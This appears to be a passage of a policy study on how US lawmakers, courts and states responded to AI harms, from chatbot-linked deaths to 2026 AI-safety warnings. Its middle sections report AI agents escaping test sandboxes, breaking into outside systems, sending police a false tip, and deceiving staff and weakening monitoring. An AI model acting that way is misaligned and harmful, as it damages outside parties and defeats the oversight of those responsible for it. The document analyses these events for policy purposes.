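The families had a kind of evidence that the insiders lacked, because a chatbot's conversations leave a complete written record that lawyers can quote. Haugen had to copy thousands of documents to show what Facebook knew, whereas the Raines' lawyers could start from their son's chatbot account. These cases show little about insiders, since hardly any of the early evidence came from one. Like the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, they suggest that the strength of the response may depend on proof as much as on sympathy for the victims.

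The victim's age also matters. Jonathan Gavalas is as much an identified victim as Sewell Setzer, and his family's allegations are at least as alarming, because they include encouragement to commit mass violence. Yet the stricter laws and the GUARD Act's ban protect only minors. Legislators face much less objection when they restrict what children use than when they restrict adults, so the emphasis on children may reflect law and politics more than emotion. Either way, identification alone does not explain which deaths led to bans.

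Courts were ready to hear these claims, though they would not have heard one based on a forecast of harm. The judge in Garcia's case still had to decide whether product liability law covered a chatbot. She allowed claims about the app's design to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Each early ruling like this gave other families reason to sue and journalists reason to cover the cases.

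### Insiders who spoke about children

To separate the effect of an insider's disclosure from that of an identified victim, we need a case where someone inside an AI company disclosed a danger to children and no child was named. A Reuters report of 14 August 2025 comes close. It described an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. Reuters did not say who supplied the document, so it may not have come from an employee.

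Hawley announced an investigation the next day. Eleven days after the report, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies to warn them about harm to children. They also cited lawsuits over individual teenagers, so the document was not their only reason. But Hawley acted on a company rule and the possibility that it had harmed children, without a named child victim. On the same day as the report, Reuters published an article about a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties who had died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot he believed to be a woman. His family named him and released the messages, but Hawley's investigation concentrated on children.

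Former Meta employees alleged that the company had suppressed research on dangers to children in its virtual reality products, which Meta denied. Two of them testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025, and their evidence concerned children whom nobody could identify.

The best-known case at OpenAI is harder to interpret. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the concerns she had raised played no part. She flatly denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, point out that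 hardly anyone in her position could prove retaliation. They are right, but that doesn't show that this dismissal was retaliation.

It is unclear whether any official acted on the dismissal. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed adding almost the same protections as their whistleblower bill to the annual defence bill, but they had introduced the whistleblower bill eight months before she lost her job. Her case may also have drawn a weaker response than the Meta document because the public learned of her internal objections from a *Wall Street Journal* report about her dismissal, which turned them into an employment dispute. Senators can investigate a written rule about children much more easily than they can settle why a company dismissed an executive.

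These few cases suggest that a disclosure about children can get a quick response without a named child, at least when it comes with a document. The response to the percentages Haugen disclosed in 2021 followed the same pattern.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

In 2026, state attorneys general used a method against OpenAI that had already worked against Meta, whose multistate settlement was less than two months old. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it, then misled the public about the risks. They say these risks include reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging users to harm themselves or others.

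Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states cite the families' wrongful-death suits as part of their evidence. The suits do not themselves establish that OpenAI is liable. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders, and wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that no court had decided the claims by late November.

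Texas sued on 23 October. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, named Altman personally as a defendant and asked the court to bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT. He cited Adam Raine's death and a complaint by the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that the suspect asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to become notorious.

Some of the states' demands have little to do with any of these people. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), one demand in the October suits would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Texas wants a court-approved independent evaluator to review every new model before OpenAI releases it there. Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification* reports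 that Paxton's complaint opens with Altman's old remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world".

The attorneys general used past harm to identified victims to ask for safeguards against future harm, which is roughly what the insiders of 2024 had been unable to obtain. The states cited recent AI security incidents as well as the deaths. A judge may well think that a ban on self-improving models goes far beyond correcting misleading claims about a chatbot, but a consumer protection suit gave officials a way to raise the distant danger in court.

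Politics may explain part of this. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. The nine October suits also came within three weeks of the midterm elections. Paxton was running for the Senate, and *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, was financing his campaign. Political motives are possible even when a suit names a victim, but they would not make the allegations false.

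The election will be a small test of how partisan the suits are. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Iowa, Kansas and Texas. From January 2027, the new attorneys general will have to decide whether to continue three suits their Republican predecessors filed.

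## The warnings of 2026, after AI agents broke out of tests

The security incidents that the states cited against OpenAI in October began in July 2026, when an AI agent that the company was testing broke into other companies' systems. They allow a rough before-and-after test of the common explanation that the lack of an identified victim muted the earlier warnings. AI employees gave much the same kind of warning as in the 2024 letter, but now something had visibly gone wrong. The affected organisations were publicly known, but nobody could point to an injured person. If the explanation is right, the 2026 warnings should have fared no better.

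### What the agents did

An AI agent uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, for instance by running programs and visiting websites. Companies test agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from outside systems. During one such test, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and got into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) give the dates in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI said that its agent was responsible and that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

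In further disclosures that autumn, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all described models breaking into or probing outside systems without permission (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI's models had reached American and Australian government websites. In October Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department site and had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that OpenAI found agents trying to deceive its staff and weaken its monitoring systems while doing internal coding work.

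These incidents belong in two places in the grid of harms. The break-ins count as realised harm because they had already happened, and the first victim was a well-known company. But the harm was modest, and most of the alarm was about what a more capable agent might do later. The victims of that future harm are as hard to identify as the people who will die on the roads next year. The incidents also fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, because they were sudden and revealed the possibility of greater harm.

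### What Congress had already begun

Washington was already paying far more attention to advanced AI before July than it had in 2024. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary government review, up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners. The administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to stop offering the public two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it persuaded OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call this an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, but for a few weeks the government had placed a binding restriction on an AI company without a victim of any kind to point to. Members of both parties objected to how it had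 done so.

Two members of the House had also published a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-sponsored the House whistleblower bill, wrote it with Lori Trahan, one of the Democrats who had questioned OpenAI in 2024. The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, pass outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

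Three bills on advanced AI appeared within two days of OpenAI's admission, but the breach may not have prompted all of them. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the first on the day of the admission, and his staff had probably written most of it before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. The bill would set up a way of testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

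The other two bills came on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act moved the safety provisions of the Obernolte and Trahan draft into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It therefore originated before the breach, though the breach may have affected its timing. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This bill does look like a response to the breach, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, ties it directly to the "unprecedented" incident. It took two days, whereas the first new bill after Haugen's leak took weeks.

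A kill switch works on a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but not on a stolen copy or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It also doesn't help a company that hasn't noticed anything wrong. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility, which suggests that detecting a rogue agent may be as hard as stopping one. The audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act address detection better, but they are harder to explain in a sentence.

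Supporters of open models drew a different lesson from the breach than supporters of tighter control, who saw a dangerous system that had escaped its owner. On 27 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and other companies announced an alliance to build open security tools. Defenders had contained the breach with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and Nvidia cited this as evidence that defenders need such models. DeLeo and colleagues found that people also drew different lessons from school shootings.

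### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

On 28 July more than 1,000 employees of firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote in a public letter that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They wanted the American government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. This request went much further than the right-to-warn letter of 2024, in which 13 insiders had asked for permission to speak.

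The 2026 letter came after the bills of 21 and 23 July, so it can't have caused them. It may well have been a response to the same breach. Watchdog groups wrote to Congress three days later to demand an investigation of the incident, and they too could cite a particular event.

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew much wider attention. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text. On 8 September he announced in a viral thread on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and a self-improving system helps build its own successors.

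Like the signatories in 2024, Coxon described a danger to everyone and named no victim. But he accused two companies by name, which gave readers someone to blame. He was also one person who had just given up his job, which makes a simpler story than 13 signatures. The day after his thread, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached outside systems during a security evaluation. This gave readers who had doubted Coxon a reason to reconsider. Nobody can separate the effect of his warning from the effect of that news.

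Senators disagreed widely that month. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence, which is close to what Coxon's warning implies. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who had questioned the insiders in 2024. Both men had the July breach to respond to as well as the resignation, so neither position is good evidence of Coxon's influence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three Senate proposals a week after the thread, from Sanders, Kennedy and Josh Hawley. Senators expected none of them to advance.

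Hawley wrote to Sam Altman that "new, disturbing evidence" about the Hugging Face breach had prompted his inquiry. The date of the letter, 9 September, can mislead because it was the day after Coxon's thread, and Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) puts the warnings in its headline. Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test after it detected rogue behaviour, accused it of redacting important details, asked 16 questions and demanded records by 1 October. His subcommittee oversees disaster management, and he treated the breach much like a disaster, asking who knew what and when. As with Meta's chatbot rules a year earlier, he had a company's conduct to investigate.

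Grassley's whistleblower bill would not have protected Coxon's thread, because he addressed it to the public.

### The bills that senators blocked

Three senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent before the Senate left for the midterm elections. John Kennedy went first, on 16 September. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The company would decide when to use the switch, while the House bill would let the government order a shutdown. Kennedy warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could in the worst case put a model beyond human control.

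Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

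Paul's objection is good against a loosely worded bill, since software that checks prescriptions poses no risk of escaping anyone's control. It is weaker against a bill that covers only the most powerful systems, as the House version does and California's SB 53 does with its computing-power threshold. A study committee would be reasonable if Congress had not already had two years of hearings and drafts.

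Warner tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 29 September. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Two other Warner bills, neither of which concerned victims, passed the Senate and went to the House. One was on cybersecurity in health care and the other on customer service at the tax agency.

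The third attempt was to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the measure closest to what the insiders of 2024 had asked for. Chuck Grassley tried the same route in late September, before the recess, and failed. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described the bill as pending on 5 November. By then its sponsors could cite a year of examples of why AI employees might need it.

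Failed requests for unanimous consent are a poor gauge of a bill's support, but they do allow one comparison. Two weeks after Paul blocked Kennedy's kill switch bill, he blocked the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in the same way, and in both cases he was worried about the breadth of the law. Bereaved mothers had campaigned for KOSA for more than four years, while the kill switch bill had no victims to speak for it. KOSA had got much further by then, but the photographs did not overcome Paul's objection.

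Committee work was also slow. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said he was "frustrated" that the committee could not consider a bill until after the election. He and Klobuchar may have been working on the draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That draft contained a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state AI laws.

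Preemption, the clause that would override state laws, is one of the main obstacles to agreement. AI companies want one national rule instead of many state ones. Safety advocates also want a national rule, but fear that Congress will replace stricter state laws with a weaker one. The FRONTIER Act has the same difficulty. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the original draft would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, including the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. So a legislator who fully believed Coxon's thread could still vote against the bill because it would override SB 53.

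Anthropic faced the same criticism when it circulated its own draft law in October. Under this draft, according to Lau and colleagues, a federal court could have blocked a model only if there was an immediate and predictable danger that it would kill or seriously injure over 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The July break-in probably would not have met that test, and a forecast like Coxon's certainly would not. Safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and the company agreed to reconsider the thresholds and the preemption clause.

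### The White House and the case against binding rules

President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September. On the 19th he blamed Democrats for rising concern about data centres and AI risk, and promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Ten days later he signed an accord on safety with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, places no burden on the government and leaves the companies in charge, so someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated can still sign it.

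Opponents of binding rules had better arguments than the word "hoax" suggests. As Paul said, legislators may regulate badly what they do not understand. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) offers him some support, reporting that Senate staff could use three ordinary chatbots but that the chamber's cybersecurity office had not approved the agents under debate. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, complained that lawmakers were writing rules for tools that many of them had never used. More than 20 companies also argued in July that restricting open-weight models would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses. The June export controls, which the administration reversed within the month, had given critics an example of hasty government action.

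Voluntary restraint also carries a legal risk. In September four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whether or not the claim succeeds, companies that agree among themselves to slow down run a risk that they would not run if a statute required all of them to do so. Still, the accord may be more enforceable than it looks. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and then skips it might face a claim for deceiving consumers. Such a claim over broken privacy promises cost Facebook $25 billion in New Mexico, subject to appeal.

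None of the reported commitments in the accord protects employees who raise concerns. A *New York Times* article published on the day of the signing reported that employees had warned OpenAI's executives that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. The 2024 signatories had described almost exactly this situation, and this time the warnings concerned tests that had since gone wrong.

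The government's next steps were also mostly voluntary or exploratory. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during tests. The Federal Trade Commission went further. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on the security incidents and their safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had already begun when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

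On 5 October, four weeks after Coxon's thread, the New York City Council heard directly from people who worked at AI companies or had recently left them, as KSAT reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The signatories of 2024 had waited 15 weeks for a hearing. But a city council has very little power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models.

### Sorting the incidents from the warnings

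Dates rule out some causes, and lawmakers' own reasons help with several others.

| Response in 2026 | Date | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order and Great American AI Act draft | June | Neither, since both came before the breach and the warnings |
| Warner's testing bill | 21 July | Probably neither, since he introduced it on the day of OpenAI's admission |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | The breach |
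| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | The June draft, perhaps hurried by the breach |
| Hawley's inquiry | 9 September | The breach, by his own account |
| Kennedy's bill | 16 September | Fear of self-improving AI, which Coxon had also raised |
| White House accord | 29 September | Incidents, warnings and companies' own pledges together |
| FTC subpoenas | By mid-October | An investigation already under way, widened to the incidents |

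Kennedy's bill is the official step most likely to have resulted from the warning, because he spoke of a future loss of control and came to the floor eight days after Coxon's thread. But the House already had a kill switch bill before Coxon resigned. The official steps with the clearest causes mostly resulted from the break-ins or from work that began earlier. The warnings seem to have added a great deal of publicity and possibly some urgency.

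State law fits this pattern too. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's thread, Governor Newsom signed two California bills, one on certifying independent evaluators of AI and the other on registering AI auditors. The legislature had therefore passed both before Coxon resigned. A day later Newsom signed 13 bills on children's safety online. In 2025, too, he acted on both kinds of danger within days of each other.

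### Other things that changed in the same months

Some of the greater attention in 2026 was a reasonable response to better evidence, not a result of quirks in how people judge risk. AI systems were visibly more capable than in 2024, and senators who had heard William Saunders forecast dangerous systems that year could now see more of what he meant. The government had also taken an interest in what the new models could do to computer security before any of them escaped a test. On 14 July, two days before Hugging Face reported an intrusion, the White House announced a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI had discovered.

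The companies' leaders were now giving warnings too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory third-party testing in June, and on 12 September he published an essay asking the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. Altman agreed the same day. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. It also asked Congress for mandatory national rules. In 2024 insiders had to contradict their employers, and a senator could wonder whom to believe. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was itself telling prospective investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Coxon's resignation, four days before Amodei's essay, may have influenced the essay's timing, but his June proposal shows that he already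 wanted tighter safeguards.

Lau and colleagues report an NBC exit poll from the election in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined two subjects, so the result isn't clear evidence of the public demand that AI insiders had lacked. A voter angry that a data centre had raised her electricity bill would give the same answer as one afraid of extinction. Data centres were a major issue in their own right. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* describes growing opposition to their construction and a Republican memo that called the issue an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, a senator from Ohio. The House passed a bill on their energy costs by 417 votes to 3, while no bill on the safety of advanced AI had reached its floor by mid-September.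 A single poll also can't show whether voters cared more than they had before July.

The election did change who will decide. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In November members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, led by George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, with more than two dozen members. It plans to help write AI bills and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises one, working out the causes and informing Congress. Much of this design came from the summer's incidents. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas or approve bills, however. A special House panel on AI might have had more authority, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

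By the start of December, Congress had still not passed a binding law on the safety of advanced AI. The lack of an identified victim does not explain this very well, because KOSA had named victims and had not become law either. The incidents and warnings of 2026 led to inquiries, bills, subpoenas and a presidential signing ceremony without an identified victim, so the year does not support the claim that the public and politicians ignore a danger until somebody has died of it. Unlike the letter of 2024, the warnings of 2026 came with a series of real events that companies admitted to.

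It is too early to compare votes on the frontier bills with votes on the chatbot bills. The GUARD Act took six months to go from introduction to committee approval, and in late November the FRONTIER Act was only four months old, a period that included an election. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing that month and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Instead, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act without his agreement. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. If the bill does not pass by 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and she will have to reintroduce it in a House her party controls, with Trump still in the White House.

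## Other explanations for the difference

The warnings of 2026 are a fourth case, alongside the Haugen leak, the right-to-warn letter and the deaths linked to chatbots. The four cases differ in much more than whether anyone could name a victim, and several of the other differences might explain the response just as well.

| Factor | Haugen leak, 2021 | Right-to-warn letter, 2024 | Chatbot deaths, from 2024 | Warnings of 2026 |
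|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified victims | Hardly any at first; families came forward from 2022 | None | Yes | No person, but several organisations |
| A realised event | Harm over several years, revealed suddenly | None | Yes | Yes, the break-ins |
| Children | Yes | No | In most of the best-known cases | No |
| Internal documents | Thousands | None with the letter; the exit agreements came out separately | Chat records | Mostly the companies' own disclosures |
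| Ready legal claim | Yes | Only over the exit agreements | Yes | Perhaps for the break-ins, not for the forecasts |
| Organised families | From 2022 | No | Yes | No |
| Expert agreement | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial, though company heads now shared the concern |
| Outcome by early December 2026 | KOSA passed the Senate once; no federal statute; Meta settlement of at least $12.1 billion | Whistleblower bill without a floor vote; some of the requests met in California's SB 53 | Laws in several states; GUARD Act through committee; ten states suing OpenAI | Several bills, none enacted; FTC subpoenas; a voluntary accord |

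Identified victims, children, organised families and a strong legal claim tend to occur together. The Haugen and chatbot cases eventually had all four, and neither set of AI warnings had more than a trace of any of them. The involvement of children could therefore explain the table just as well as identified victims. More cases of the same kind would not do much to separate these explanations, because one feature often leads to another. When a child dies, the parents may hire a lawyer, who may introduce them to other parents.

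The timing helps a little, because senators acted on Haugen's leak within weeks, before any families had organised. But we can't tell from that episode how much of their response was due to the children and how much to the documents.

Expert agreement varies too little across these cases to explain much of the difference in political response. Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, and no court has settled what caused the chatbot deaths. On the gravest AI risks, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes some experts who think the danger is decades away and others who think harm to society as a whole could come within months.

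### Children

Haugen's documents gave Republicans and Democrats something to agree on. Two days after she testified, Gordon (2021), in *Big Tobacco wars hint at how long Congress could take*, reported that Republicans were angry with social media companies over what they saw as bias against conservatives, and Democrats over hate speech and incitement to violence. Republicans wanted platforms to remove less content and Democrats wanted them to remove more, but both could support protecting teenagers. Gautam Hans, a technology law expert at Vanderbilt University, told Gordon that it was easier to find consensus on that issue.

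The best evidence for this explanation is that the victims of trafficking and drug cartels in Haugen's documents were just as anonymous as the teenagers but prompted far fewer bills and lawsuits.

Concern about children explains how the legislative process began better than how it ended, though. It helped to bring senators together in 2021, but five years later the House and Senate still could not agree on a text. Bills that are not about children also find support in both parties. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act had three sponsors from each party, and a Democrat and a Republican introduced the FRONTIER Act together. Matt Stoller, who campaigns against concentrated business power, told Gordon that Congress had been heading towards legislation before Haugen appeared and that she added momentum.

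### Documents and secrecy

A senator has to trust an insider to act on their opinion, but can use a document to compare what a company knew with what it told the public. Bommasani and colleagues describe how cigarette companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Lawsuits exposed the deception. In 1998 the attorneys general of 52 states and territories reached a settlement with the four largest companies, worth an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

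AI insiders have had much less evidence to show. Confidentiality agreements restrained them, and the right-to-warn letter accepted that employees should protect trade secrets. Damaging documents may also not exist. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report possible faults by email, because opposing lawyers may later use the emails in court. The paper concludes that companies will tend not to write dangers down unless the law requires it.

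Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because AI companies have published alarming statements about their own models. In April 2025 OpenAI stated that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The next month Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Neither statement caused nearly as much stir as Haugen's percentages. Both concerned a serious danger, but it lay in the future and the companies had not hidden it. Haugen's documents probably had much of their effect because of the gap between Facebook's private research and its public assurances.

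A company's own announcement can still persuade a legislator. Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI. She wrote this before the July break-ins and had no victim to point to. But she had questioned OpenAI about its safety practices two years earlier, so she was not a typical member of Congress.

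### What a court needs

A private plaintiff generally needs to show an injury. Parents who have lost a child can do this, but an engineer who fears a catastrophe in three years cannot. A lawsuit lets lawyers demand a company's files, which reporters quote in stories that senators read. The injury requirement may therefore widen the gap in news coverage and hearings as well as in damages, even if nobody feels more sympathy for one kind of victim than another.

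Attorneys general increase the effect because they can seek penalties for a whole state at once and negotiate over how a product works, as they did with Meta.

Courts are a poor substitute for rules made in advance. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell student who in 1988 released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Morris was the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and received probation, a fine and community service. The weaknesses his program exposed remained as the internet became a commercial network. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also did something their makers had not intended, and punishing the makers would not by itself make the next test safer.

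The injury requirement explains private lawsuits well but public enforcement less well, as New Mexico's privacy case against Facebook shows. Congress can hold a hearing on any subject without meeting such a requirement.

### Lobbying, free speech and China

Some obstacles stop both kinds of bill, as Rand Paul's objections to the kill switch bill and the Kids Online Safety Act showed. The free speech argument is also made against AI safety measures, although victims' stories play no part there. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* argues that AI systems are code and information, so controls on them conflict with the spirit of the First Amendment and perhaps its letter.

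Lobbying is harder to trace because much of it happens in private. In October, the financial news service Newsquawk relayed a report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic held it up. They disagreed over whether companies should only have to disclose risks or whether the Commerce Department should also have a lasting power to seek court orders against them. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence about this bill. But in the dispute it describes, both sides accepted that the danger was real and disagreed about enforcement, which a named victim would not obviously have settled.

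Fear of losing to China affects AI safety bills much more than children's bills. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom against SB 1047, complaining that it put too much weight on hypothetical risks and might damage American competitiveness. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* treats the danger of AI as a reason to move faster, arguing that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries improve their offensive ones. Someone who accepts that argument can fully believe an insider's warning and still vote against a pause.

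The White House was also an obstacle until it changed course. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the oversight proposed in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have clashed with White House policy less than three months earlier. The insiders who gave warnings in 2024 and 2025 may have been partly unlucky in their timing.

These obstacles help explain why Congress has enacted neither KOSA nor a law on advanced AI. But most of them apply to both, so they cannot explain why KOSA won 91 votes in the Senate while the whistleblower bill has never had a vote. Delay is not unusual either. In 1994 seven tobacco executives swore to a House committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and their companies' documents contradicted them. Gordon reports that Congress still took another 15 years to pass tobacco legislation,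 and at that pace a law prompted by Haugen's leak would arrive in 2036.

### The case for giving realised harm more weight

All the explanations so far treat the weaker response to forecasts as something that went wrong or got in the way. A more serious rival holds that legislators were right. The argument has three premises:

1. People can investigate what caused a harm that has happened, while they can only dispute a forecast.
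2. Acting on a false alarm costs something.
3. Legislators can fit a remedy to a harm they understand.

If all these explanations hold, a senator who acts faster on Facebook's research than on William Saunders's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is weighing the evidence properly, and the difference needs no psychological explanation.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best defence of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have neither basis, so they are personal judgements, and they vary by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom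 because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. The argument therefore supports treating present harms and future risks differently, which the common explanation attributes to emotion.

The premise about causes is weaker than it looks in these cases. The surveys Haugen leaked could not establish what had caused the girls' distress, and the cause of the chatbot deaths is still in dispute. The cause of the July 2026 break-ins is clear, because OpenAI admitted what its agent had done, but the damage was modest. If legislators cared mostly about proven causes, they should have responded more strongly to the break-ins than to the leak.

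History supports Narayanan and Kapoor on false alarms. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, recalls how the American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The government limited exports, proposed a back door for the authorities and opened a criminal investigation of one programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. The paper also cites a 1995 bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein whose first draft would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making on the internet. But the Oklahoma City bombing prompted that bill, so waiting for actual harm does not protect anyone from bad laws.

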